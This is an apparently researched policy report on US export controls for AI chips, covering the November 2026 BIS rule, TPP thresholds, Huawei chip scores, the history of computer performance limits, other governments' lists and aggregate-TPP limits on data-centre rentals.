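The rule of 19 November 2026 made larger changes. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS removed both transistor-count routes for designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, the countries already under the chip controls (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5) or the five that BIS added in the same rule. A foundry can generally overcome the presumption only for those of these designers that are approved or authorized, and it has to check each customer's location and its parent's headquarters separately.

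This seems to leave Chinese designers no way to overcome the presumption, because BIS does not allow them to become approved or authorized. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, has 19 billion transistors, and its AI circuits have a TPP of about 350. Before November, TSMC could have cleared it by attesting to the transistor count. Now TSMC would apparently have to treat it as a data-centre accelerator and apply for a licence. BIS may have decided that it could no longer trust any transistor count when a Chinese designer placed the order. If so, it accepted a very large number of false inclusions.

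BIS also added a licence requirement for 3A090.a chips that a foundry or packager ships to any country for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The AI Diffusion Rule had already placed these chips under a worldwide licence requirement in 2025, but BIS declined to enforce that broad framework and has now rescinded it. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel and other countries outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan, unless BIS has already approved them. An Israeli start-up with a fast new accelerator would need a licence before TSMC could ship the chips to Israel.

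### The industry's objections

In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American industry by revenue, asked BIS to narrow the presumption. Its broadest request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it called unlikely to be used in AI training. This would free many phone, router and television chips from the paperwork. But at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980, above the 1,600 floor, and a performance density high enough for 3A090.a. The association offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as fast links between dies. With that condition the request is reasonable, because small chips without fast links are poorly suited to building a training computer.

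The association also asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It argued that these runs produce only a few hundred dies of each design and that each die's transistor count is fixed before shipping. In case BIS wanted some control, it suggested a cap of 600 dies or 10 wafers for each customer per run. The fixed transistor count doesn't fully answer BIS's concern about packaging, because a customer can still put several dies in one package. The small numbers are the better argument, since even 600 dies as powerful as the 910B's would equal only about 200 H100s.

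Another objection was that the rule required the packager's attestation too early. If the designer was neither approved nor authorized and another company did the packaging, the foundry needed an attestation from the approved packager before it shipped the wafers. By then the packager had seen only the plan for the package, so it could not truthfully vouch for the finished product. BIS could have asked for an attestation about the plan and a report if the finished package differed. Since November, the problem has affected fewer designers because many can no longer use this route.

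The association also asked BIS to exclude dummy transistors, which do no calculations and are added to keep the chip's surface even during manufacturing. Under the rule, foundries that use design software must count "both active and passive" transistors. This may include dummies, but BIS did not define the terms. In the April 2026 rule, BIS changed only the deadline and granted none of these requests.

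### Huawei's chips under the American formula

Any chip with published specifications can be scored under 3A090, whoever makes it. Huawei's engineers gave the 910C's speed in a 2025 paper about the company's servers. The figures for the 950 series come from plans Huawei announced in September 2025. Those plans scheduled the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT for the end of that year. The figure for the 910B is a common estimate, because Huawei has sold several versions.

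| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 320 at 16 bits | about 5,120 | 32% |
| Ascend 910C | 752 at 16 bits | 12,032 | 76% |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 51% |

These Huawei accelerators all have a TPP above 4,800, so they meet the definition of an AI chip in 3A090.a whatever their performance density. The American thresholds need no adjustment to cover them.

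Huawei's chip output is far less certain. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis put the year's output at about 800,000. Part of the difference may come from what each counted, including whether they counted chips made with the TSMC dies.

Estimates for 2026 are mostly reports of what companies planned:

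- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend products, including dies in stock.
- Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR during the year.
- Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aimed for about 500,000 accelerators.

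By TPP, 600,000 910Cs would equal about 456,000 H100s, and 750,000 950PRs would equal about 379,000. Adding the two figures could overstate Huawei's output, because the company may have moved production from the older chip to the newer one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, several hundred thousand H100-equivalents are enough for many large training runs.

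Outsiders make such estimates by multiplying several uncertain numbers. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², and each 910C needs two working dies. Suppose SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, used 30,000 wafers a year for them. If 30% of the dies worked, Huawei could build 360,000 910Cs. At 70%, it could build 840,000, provided it had enough HBM. SMIC does not publish its yield, so even an analyst who knew the exact wafer count could be wrong by a factor of two.

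### Definition and jurisdiction

Anyone can use a definition to classify a chip, but a government needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the people who make, sell or own the chip, to obtain records. Because TSMC complies with BIS's rules, BIS can require it to report what it makes for an authorized designer, how many it sold and what the designer said about itself. BIS also gets records from licence applications and from notices under the licence exceptions.

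BIS also claims legal authority over Huawei's chips. In May 2025 it issued guidance that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably designed or made with American technology in breach of its rules, and that companies using them risked penalties. The guidance may discourage buyers outside China, but it doesn't give BIS a record of sales, because SMIC doesn't send BIS quarterly reports and Huawei doesn't apply for licences to sell Ascend chips to data centres in China.

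The November changes could make this problem worse. A Chinese company that can no longer have its phone chips made at TSMC may move its orders to SMIC, if SMIC's less advanced processes are good enough. TSMC would then no longer see the company's products, and BIS would know less about them. BIS may accept that loss in order to keep the company out of the best factories, but inspectors would find it harder to count chips.

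American records have gaps as well. Foundries do not have to file quarterly reports about approved designers, so those reports leave out Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company, Alphabet. US law also makes most export-licence information confidential. An international inspectorate could easily copy the 3A090 thresholds into a treaty, but it would have no automatic right to BIS's files and no comparable records from China.

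To count Chinese accelerators, the inspectorate would need China to declare them or to let inspectors into the factories. Factories would be a good place to start, because few can make such chips and every die has to pass through one of them. Inspectors could compare the number of wafers with the number of working dies, and both with deliveries of HBM. Chips made before the inspections began, including those that contain the Sophgo dies, would already be in data centres or warehouses, so inspectors would depend on the owners' declarations.

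## Earlier computer controls and other governments' definitions

An inspectorate that adopted the 3A090 thresholds would have to update them as chips improved. The US government has faced this problem before. From August 1991 to April 2006, it scored whole computers on a single scale and required licences for those above a limit, which it kept raising as ordinary products reached it.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

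During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their technology controls through a committee called CoCom. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries until the mid-1980s. This became impractical because factories around the world were making personal computers by the million. Officials needed a number that would separate supercomputers from office machines.

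They chose Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, it was a peak figure adjusted for the length of the numbers. The exporter multiplied the rate of operations at each length by a factor and used the highest result:

factor = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 16-bit operation counted as half. If a processor could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, it scored twice as high at 16 bits (4 × ½ = 2). Under TPP, its 16-bit and 64-bit scores would be the same.

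*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces most of the changes in the limit. The first two figures below are the government's general definition of a high-performance computer. The others are the limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
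| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, so many would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 limit.

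Officials set the later limits by asking manufacturers what would soon be on sale. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), companies expected eight-processor machines with about 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so President Clinton set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

These forecasts could be wrong. The White House justified the rise to 190,000 by predicting that ten companies would sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found only one making such a server. Others saw no market for such a powerful machine or had no software for it. The government had eased controls on computers that buyers in China could not yet get elsewhere.

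Limits that stayed too low also created unnecessary work for officials. A 1997 law required them to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to the countries of concern, though Congress later let that figure rise. In January 2002, a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to control.

### A range that closes

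Goodman and his co-authors proposed setting the limit high enough to leave out computers that governments cannot realistically control because too many companies make and sell them. The limit should also be low enough to cover the computers needed for important military work. No limit makes sense if the computers that cannot be controlled are more powerful than that work requires.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military research applications started at about 7,000 and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have worked in 1995. But they expected the uncontrollable level to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put it above the starting points of both groups. They recommended reviewing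 the limit at least once a year.

Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that denying controllable hardware would seriously hinder.

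With AI, the range can also close from the other end. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed limit on training goes out of date because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a capable model. It proposes that an expert panel revise the limit, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computation. The proposal concerns training runs, but the problem applies to chips too. Faster gaming cards put pressure on BIS to raise its threshold, while better algorithms make the cards that a higher threshold would release more useful.

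### Linking many small machines

The limit applied to one computer at a time, and by the late 1990s researchers were linking ordinary computers into clusters. GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from readily available parts. GAO called the control system "ineffective" for this reason. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three other ways to measure a computer, and none would have solved the problem.

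Experts disagreed about how much a cluster could do. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that the skills to build one were available worldwide but that running one was harder. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) noted that nobody had yet shown how much time and money it would take to adapt major defence programs to linked processors. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single large machine, while the State Department told GAO that clusters had made effective control impossible.

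The Defense Department's argument is weaker for AI because developers write their training software for thousands of linked chips from the start, whereas weapons designers had old programs to rewrite. A buyer still needs fast links and skilled engineers, but much of the software is free.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations a second. The main reason, according to BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), was that CTP counted the sound and video instructions added to cheap processors. These instructions worked on short numbers, so counting them overstated the processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP therefore treated racks of ordinary processors as equal to specialised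 supercomputers.

APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, used in some supercomputers, apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. BIS based the weights roughly on how close each type came to its peak performance in practice. It set the limit at 0.75 WT. Since 1999 officials had also considered counting processors or measuring memory and interconnect bandwidth, but these measures were hard to define or required confidential data from manufacturers. BIS has since used both kinds of bandwidth in its rules for AI chips.

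APP did not solve the cluster problem. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) uses the example of an AMD processor that scores 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of them scores about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit, because Cray connected them with its own specialised network. If a buyer puts the same 1,024 processors in four-processor servers connected by Ethernet, the cluster scores 0.00624 WT, because the guide counts only the fastest server when standard networks connect the machines.

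This was deliberate. BIS said the limit took account of clusters that China had already built from ordinary parts, and that it wanted to concentrate on specialised machines. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 WT over other values. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence.

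### How long 4,800 can last

BIS has kept its TPP threshold of 4,800 since 2022. How soon ordinary products will reach it depends on how fast they improve. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2023 that the peak 32-bit speed of GPUs had doubled about every 2.3 years since 2010. If TPP grows at the same rate, the waiting time in years is:

2.3 × log₂(4,800 ÷ current TPP)

For the RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card from March 2025, this gives 2.3 × log₂(4,800 ÷ 1,976) = 2.3 × 1.28 = 2.9 years. Intel's fastest laptop processors of January 2026 perform about 180 trillion 8-bit operations a second if all their processing units work at once, which is a TPP of 1,440. They would need 2.3 × 1.74 = 4.0 years.

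Recent gaming cards have improved more slowly. The RTX 5090's TPP is 27% higher than that of the RTX 4090, which Nvidia released 27 months earlier. At that rate, TPP would double every 6.6 years.

| Product type | Doubling every 2.3 years | Doubling every 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range gaming card | early 2028 | 2033 |
| Fast laptop processor | early 2030 | 2037 |

The slower rate may be the better guide for gaming cards because it comes from TPP itself, though it is based on only two products. Laptop processors could improve faster than either rate because their makers only recently began adding large AI circuits. Nvidia can also keep a card just below the threshold, as it did with the 5090 D.

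On either estimate, the threshold is becoming outdated much more slowly than the MTOPS limits did. BIS also has an intermediate step that officials lacked for most of the 1990s, because a gaming card above 4,800 may need only a notice. But requiring a notice for every mid-range card sold to China would create a lot of paperwork for products used mostly for games.

### The Wassenaar computer entry

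The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members, about 40 states, agree on a common list of goods, but each decides under its own law what to license. They adopted APP in December 2005 and have raised the limit several times. In December 2009 they agreed to double it to 1.5 WT, and BIS implemented that change. Recent versions of the list set the limit at 70 WT.

The list has no entry that identifies AI chips by TPP. An AI server can still exceed 70 WT, but only because of its 64-bit speed. These are approximate scores for Nvidia's eight-chip servers, leaving out the few WT that the CPUs add:

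| Chip | TPP per chip | APP per server (WT) | Above 70 WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 161 | yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 89 | yes |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 3 | no |

APP ranks the servers in the opposite order from TPP. In Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for 4-bit arithmetic. An accelerator with no 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero, however fast it was. BIS left short formats out of APP in 2006 because they made ordinary computers look too powerful, and AI developers now do most of their work in those formats.

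All Wassenaar members would have to agree to add an AI-chip entry. Russia, a member, has blocked other additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so governments that want new controls have mostly added them to their own lists.

### National and EU lists

The European Union applies one list in all its member states. Its 2025 update, in force since November of that year, added quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment and what the European Commission described as advanced computing chips and assemblies, such as programmable chips. This last category overlaps with 3A090 in subject, but the Commission did not present it as a copy of the American thresholds. An exporter in the EU would therefore have to check a chip against each list separately.

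The other governments have mainly added controls on quantum computers, on the machines that make chips or on particular buyers:

| Government | General measure for computers | AI-chip entry | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | APP, through the EU list | the EU category | Lithography and other chipmaking machines |
| United Kingdom | APP | apparently none | Quantum computers and some chip technology, in 2024 |
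| Japan | APP | apparently none | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in 2023 |
| South Korea | APP | apparently none | Mostly follows the multilateral lists |
| Taiwan | APP, through a list based on the EU's | none of its own; may adopt the EU category | Huawei and SMIC added as restricted buyers, in 2025 |

These lists change often, and Taiwan's in particular may change after the EU's does.

Their governments have had little need for a TPP test so far. American companies design most of the world's AI accelerators outside China, and BIS claims authority over those chips wherever TSMC makes them and wherever later owners send them. A Dutch or Japanese reseller therefore has to follow 3A090 even if its own government has no equivalent, but that government has no reason of its own to count the chips.

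### Malaysia

Malaysia has defined AI chips by their origin. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that a permit is required to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The ministry relied on a general clause in Malaysia's strategic trade law, which requires a company to give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that it suspects someone will misuse. The ministry said it was still considering adding the chips to its formal list.

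The announcement gave no performance threshold, so it is unclear whether an H20 or an RTX 5090 counts as "high-performance". A Huawei Ascend 910C is outside the rule because it is not American, even though its TPP is well above 4,800. Malaysia was responding to US concern about smuggling through its ports, and a definition based on origin suits that purpose. However, an inspector could not use it to measure how much AI computing power Malaysia has.

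The permit rule also does not cover chips that stay in the country. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026, around the time BIS added Malaysia to its licence requirements, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If the final rule uses "GPU" literally, it will include gaming cards and leave out Google's and Huawei's accelerators, which are not GPUs.

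Asking for both figures is sensible because officials can compare them. An eight-chip H100 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts, or about 13 with cooling, so 1,000 H100s need roughly 1.7 megawatts. If a data centre reports 1,000 GPUs and uses 10 megawatts, more than 8 megawatts are unaccounted for. Ordinary servers may be using that power, but officials would know which data centre to ask about it.

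### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators have either referred to BIS's definition in their bills or written a threshold from it into the text. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, refers to ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, two of the related .z paragraphs and any successor to them, so its coverage would change if BIS changed its thresholds, without a vote in Congress. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over some foreign ones, specified a TPP of 4,800. Congress left that bill out of the defence act for 2026.

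A law that refers to the ECCN stays current, but BIS can narrow it by amending its own list. Writing the performance threshold into the law prevents this but makes the threshold harder to update. The 1997 law on computer exports was an awkward compromise that let the president raise its MTOPS threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months. At the time, the fastest ordinary processors could double in speed within a year.

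### One building under several definitions

Because the lists measure different things, the same data centre can hold many covered chips under one government's definition and none under another's:

| Hardware in the data centre | US 3A090 or 4A090 | Wassenaar computer entry | Malaysian permit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | covered | covered | covered |
| Blackwell Ultra servers | covered | not covered | covered |
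| Huawei Ascend 910C servers | covered | probably not covered | not covered |
| Scientific computer with 18 AMD EPYC 9965 CPUs | not covered | covered | probably not covered |

The last row assumes that specially designed hardware connects the CPUs. Each CPU performs about 13.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 4.1 WT, so 18 of them score about 75 WT. They have no matrix circuits and would be a poor choice for training a large model.

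These differences mean that exporters have to check more than one list. They are a bigger problem for a treaty under which states declare their AI chips. A state that used the Wassenaar entry could honestly report no covered computers in a building with 10,000 Blackwell Ultras, while the United States counted all 10,000. The parties would have to agree on one definition before comparing declarations. They would also have to agree on who could amend it, because any party could block an update if amendments required unanimity.

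## From single chips to data centres: adding up computing power

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so a government that wants to control training has to judge whole data centres as well as single processors. The usual method is to count the covered chips of each type, multiply each count by that chip's TPP and add up the results:

aggregate TPP = n₁ × TPP₁ + n₂ × TPP₂ + …

where each n is the number of covered chips of one type. A site with 500 H100s and 100 B200s has an aggregate TPP of (500 × 15,832) + (100 × 36,000), or about 11.5 million. Officials then compare the total with a limit.

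A chip outside the definition normally adds nothing to the total, even if it came close to being covered. Ten thousand H20s have the same peak arithmetic performance as about 1,500 H100s, but under a rule that counts only 3A090 chips, their aggregate TPP would be zero. The result depends on the rule's wording, and the US government has tried three quite different designs since 2023.

### The cluster definition of 2023

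President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- A network faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them, either directly or through other machines.
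- Its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10²⁰ operations a second.

The order did not refer to 3A090 or to any type of chip. Gaming cards, CPUs and Huawei accelerators would all have counted if the network was fast enough. The network condition partly served as a chip definition, because a company that linked gaming cards with ordinary 10-gigabit cables would have had nothing to report. A company that divided its chips between two buildings would also have had nothing to report.

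The definition's main weakness was that it gave no bit length. To reach 10²⁰ operations a second, a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only half as many at 8 bits. For Blackwell Ultra, the number falls from 40,000 at 16 bits to about 6,700 at 4 bits, so an owner of 10,000 of these chips and an official could have disagreed about whether the cluster had to be reported. In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule that excluded sparsity and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, but still did not specify a bit length. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

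Even if computing power were measured at 8-bit precision, the order would have covered only very large sites. A cluster at the limit, running at 30% of its peak performance, could train GPT-4 in about eight days.

### Country totals and small buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, added up covered chips by country and by buyer instead of by site. It required a licence to send them anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 close allies and for some other sales. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. Under the rule, the 18 allies had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries had none, and a middle group that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had national caps. For most of this group, the cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027,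 or about 50,000 H100s.

Companies that BIS had vetted could go beyond the cap. A vetted company from a middle-group country could obtain more than six times the TPP otherwise available to its whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Small buyers had a separate exception. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives its limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, in any number of shipments:

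26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 1,700 H100s

The allowance reset each January, so a buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years. BIS would still have known about the larger deliveries, because sellers had to notify it before any shipment of 3.2 million aggregate TPP or more (about 200 H100s), according to JD Supra.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the rule applied "regardless of use case or cluster size" and to consumer products as well as data-centre ones. The small-buyer exception partly answered this by sparing most modest clusters a licence application. But SIA was right that a national total is the same whether a country has one site with 50,000 H100s or a thousand sites with 50 each. This is a serious problem for an inspector looking for large training runs, though it matters little to a government that wants to limit a country's total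 computing power.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the same announcement warned suppliers about cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers, calling such training a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS set no limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

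### The 12 million limit

By then, renting had become an obvious way around the chip controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while Chinese companies rented capacity in data centres there. One supplier, Singapore-based Megaspeed, provides computing power to Chinese companies from sites in Southeast Asia. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), it is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

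BIS (2026) announced its response on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. In the announcement, BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The announcement also uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents used "artificial intelligence", but this does not change which chips the rule covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the rule uses the term so broadly that "SI tools" include programs that recommend products to shoppers, according to the definition Holland & Knight quote.

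Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Lawyers' counts of the embargoed countries range from 22 to 24. The rule covers 3A090 chips, the 4A090 and .z products that contain them, and associated software and technology, but not separately sold HBM.

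For the H100 and the B200, the limit works out like this:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed it

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 334 B200s exceed it

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 54,000 to 60,000 | 201 to 223 |

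The range for Blackwell Ultra comes from two estimates of its 4-bit speed, and the choice between them can determine whether a sale needs a licence. Nvidia sells the chip in racks of 72. National Law Review uses a TPP of 54,000, which puts three racks at about 11.7 million, below the limit. A TPP of 60,000 puts them at nearly 13 million, above it. To know which side of the limit a sale falls on, a supplier would need the specification of the exact version it was selling.

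WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. It is less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers, but that allowance limited what a buyer could import in a year, while the new limit applies to how much capacity restricted companies can use at any time, including on chips that arrived years ago.

A restricted company that stayed just below the limit, with 757 H100s running at 30% of peak, would need nearly three years to train GPT-4. The limit would slow an efficient developer less, since DeepSeek could have trained its V3 model in about five months with 757 of its H800s. A company could also run many copies of a model on 757 H100s. The rule therefore does more to slow large training runs than to keep Chinese companies from using AI.

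A site of this size is also hard to notice from outside. With cooling, 758 H100s use about 1.3 megawatts, whereas BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

### What goes into the total

The rule counts the capacity that restricted companies can use, not the capacity of the building. BIS also applies an older control, in force since November 2023, on hardware exported "for an entity" that is a restricted company, wherever that company is located. BIS now says that this control also applies when a restricted company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two controls can lead to different results for the same customer:

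| Data centre outside the US | Rented by one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP rented | 12 million limit | Majority-use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s | 900 (45%) | 14.2 million | exceeded | not met |
| 500 H100s | 300 (60%) | 4.7 million | not exceeded | met |
| 100,000 H100s | 700 (0.7%) | 11.1 million | not exceeded | not met |
| 10,000 H20s | all | 0 | not exceeded | does not apply |

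The last row is a false exclusion if the aim is to limit Chinese access to computing power. The 10,000 H20s have nearly sixteen times the total memory bandwidth of the 757 H100s that the rule would allow. The cutoff is equally sharp for gaming cards. The RTX 5090 counts towards the total because its TPP is above 4,800, but the RTX 5090 D, at 4,750, does not.

The rule is less clear for sites that mix controlled and uncontrolled chips. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum for "all of the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group", which would leave out the H20s in a building that also had H100s. National Law Review describes it as the sum for all the chips in the group. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s and 10,000 H20s at the same site, the total is 6.3 million under WilmerHale's description and about 30 million under National Law Review's. WilmerHale's version fits the rest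 of the rule better, since BIS has no reason to add up hardware that it does not control. Under either version, the rule does not apply to a site that holds only H20s, because no shipment to it would contain a covered item.

It is also unclear whether an operator has to add together the computing power used by all its restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s have 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million between them. Some law firms write that the limit applies to access by "companies", while others write "a company". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power by customer group. A cautious operator would count the total across all restricted customers.

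TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental makes no difference. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it, though it can do 36 times as much computing.

To stop operators from dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, under which a digital link is enough if it lets sites "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Read literally, the "and" requires sites to do all three, so two buildings that share work but keep separate data might not count as linked. Katten's summary has "or" instead. Large cloud companies probably meet either version because they run their sites as a common pool. Morrison Foerster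 suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest.

A restricted company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It could not easily use all 7,000 chips for one training run, and if it connected them well enough to do so, BIS could argue that they had become linked. The company would not need to connect them for inference.

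The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. According to National Law Review, the licence requirement applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering this control, though other rules might apply.

The three designs compare as follows:

| | 2023 executive order | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
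|---|---|---|---|
| What officials add up | Capacity of one cluster | Covered chips sent to a country or buyer | Covered capacity that restricted companies can use |
| Limit | 10²⁰ operations a second | 26.9 million TPP a year for small buyers, plus country caps | 12 million TPP |
| Limit in H100s | About 50,500 or 101,000 | About 1,700 | 757 |
| Uncovered chips | Counted | Not counted | Apparently not counted |
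| Several sites | Judged separately | Added up by country or buyer | Added up if linked |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | Rescinded, never enforced | In force |

### What suppliers and operators have to find out

Suppliers rarely know who rents the machines they sell. BIS therefore expects them to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether a restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

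The checks also have to go beyond the direct customer. If a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing, the capacity counts as provided "for" the Beijing company. Holland & Knight report that BIS also includes customers who supply finished models to restricted companies. A data-centre operator can see who pays for its machines but may be unable to find out who will receive the model.

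If an operator starts renting enough capacity to restricted companies to exceed the limit after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn their customers about this. The rule still covers chips built into foreign-made servers, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. BIS reviews applications case by case.

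Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is apparently not enough, so operators depend partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant", though the agency seems to have the 12 million limit in mind. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days.

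### Five countries and the monthly reports

Separately, the rule requires a licence to send covered chips and servers, in any quantity and for any use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well each country's export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies, but other firms' summaries do not include this requirement. The UAE was already subject to the 2023 chip controls, so this may be a change of terms more than a new restriction.

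Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports each transaction by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the detailed ECCN, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

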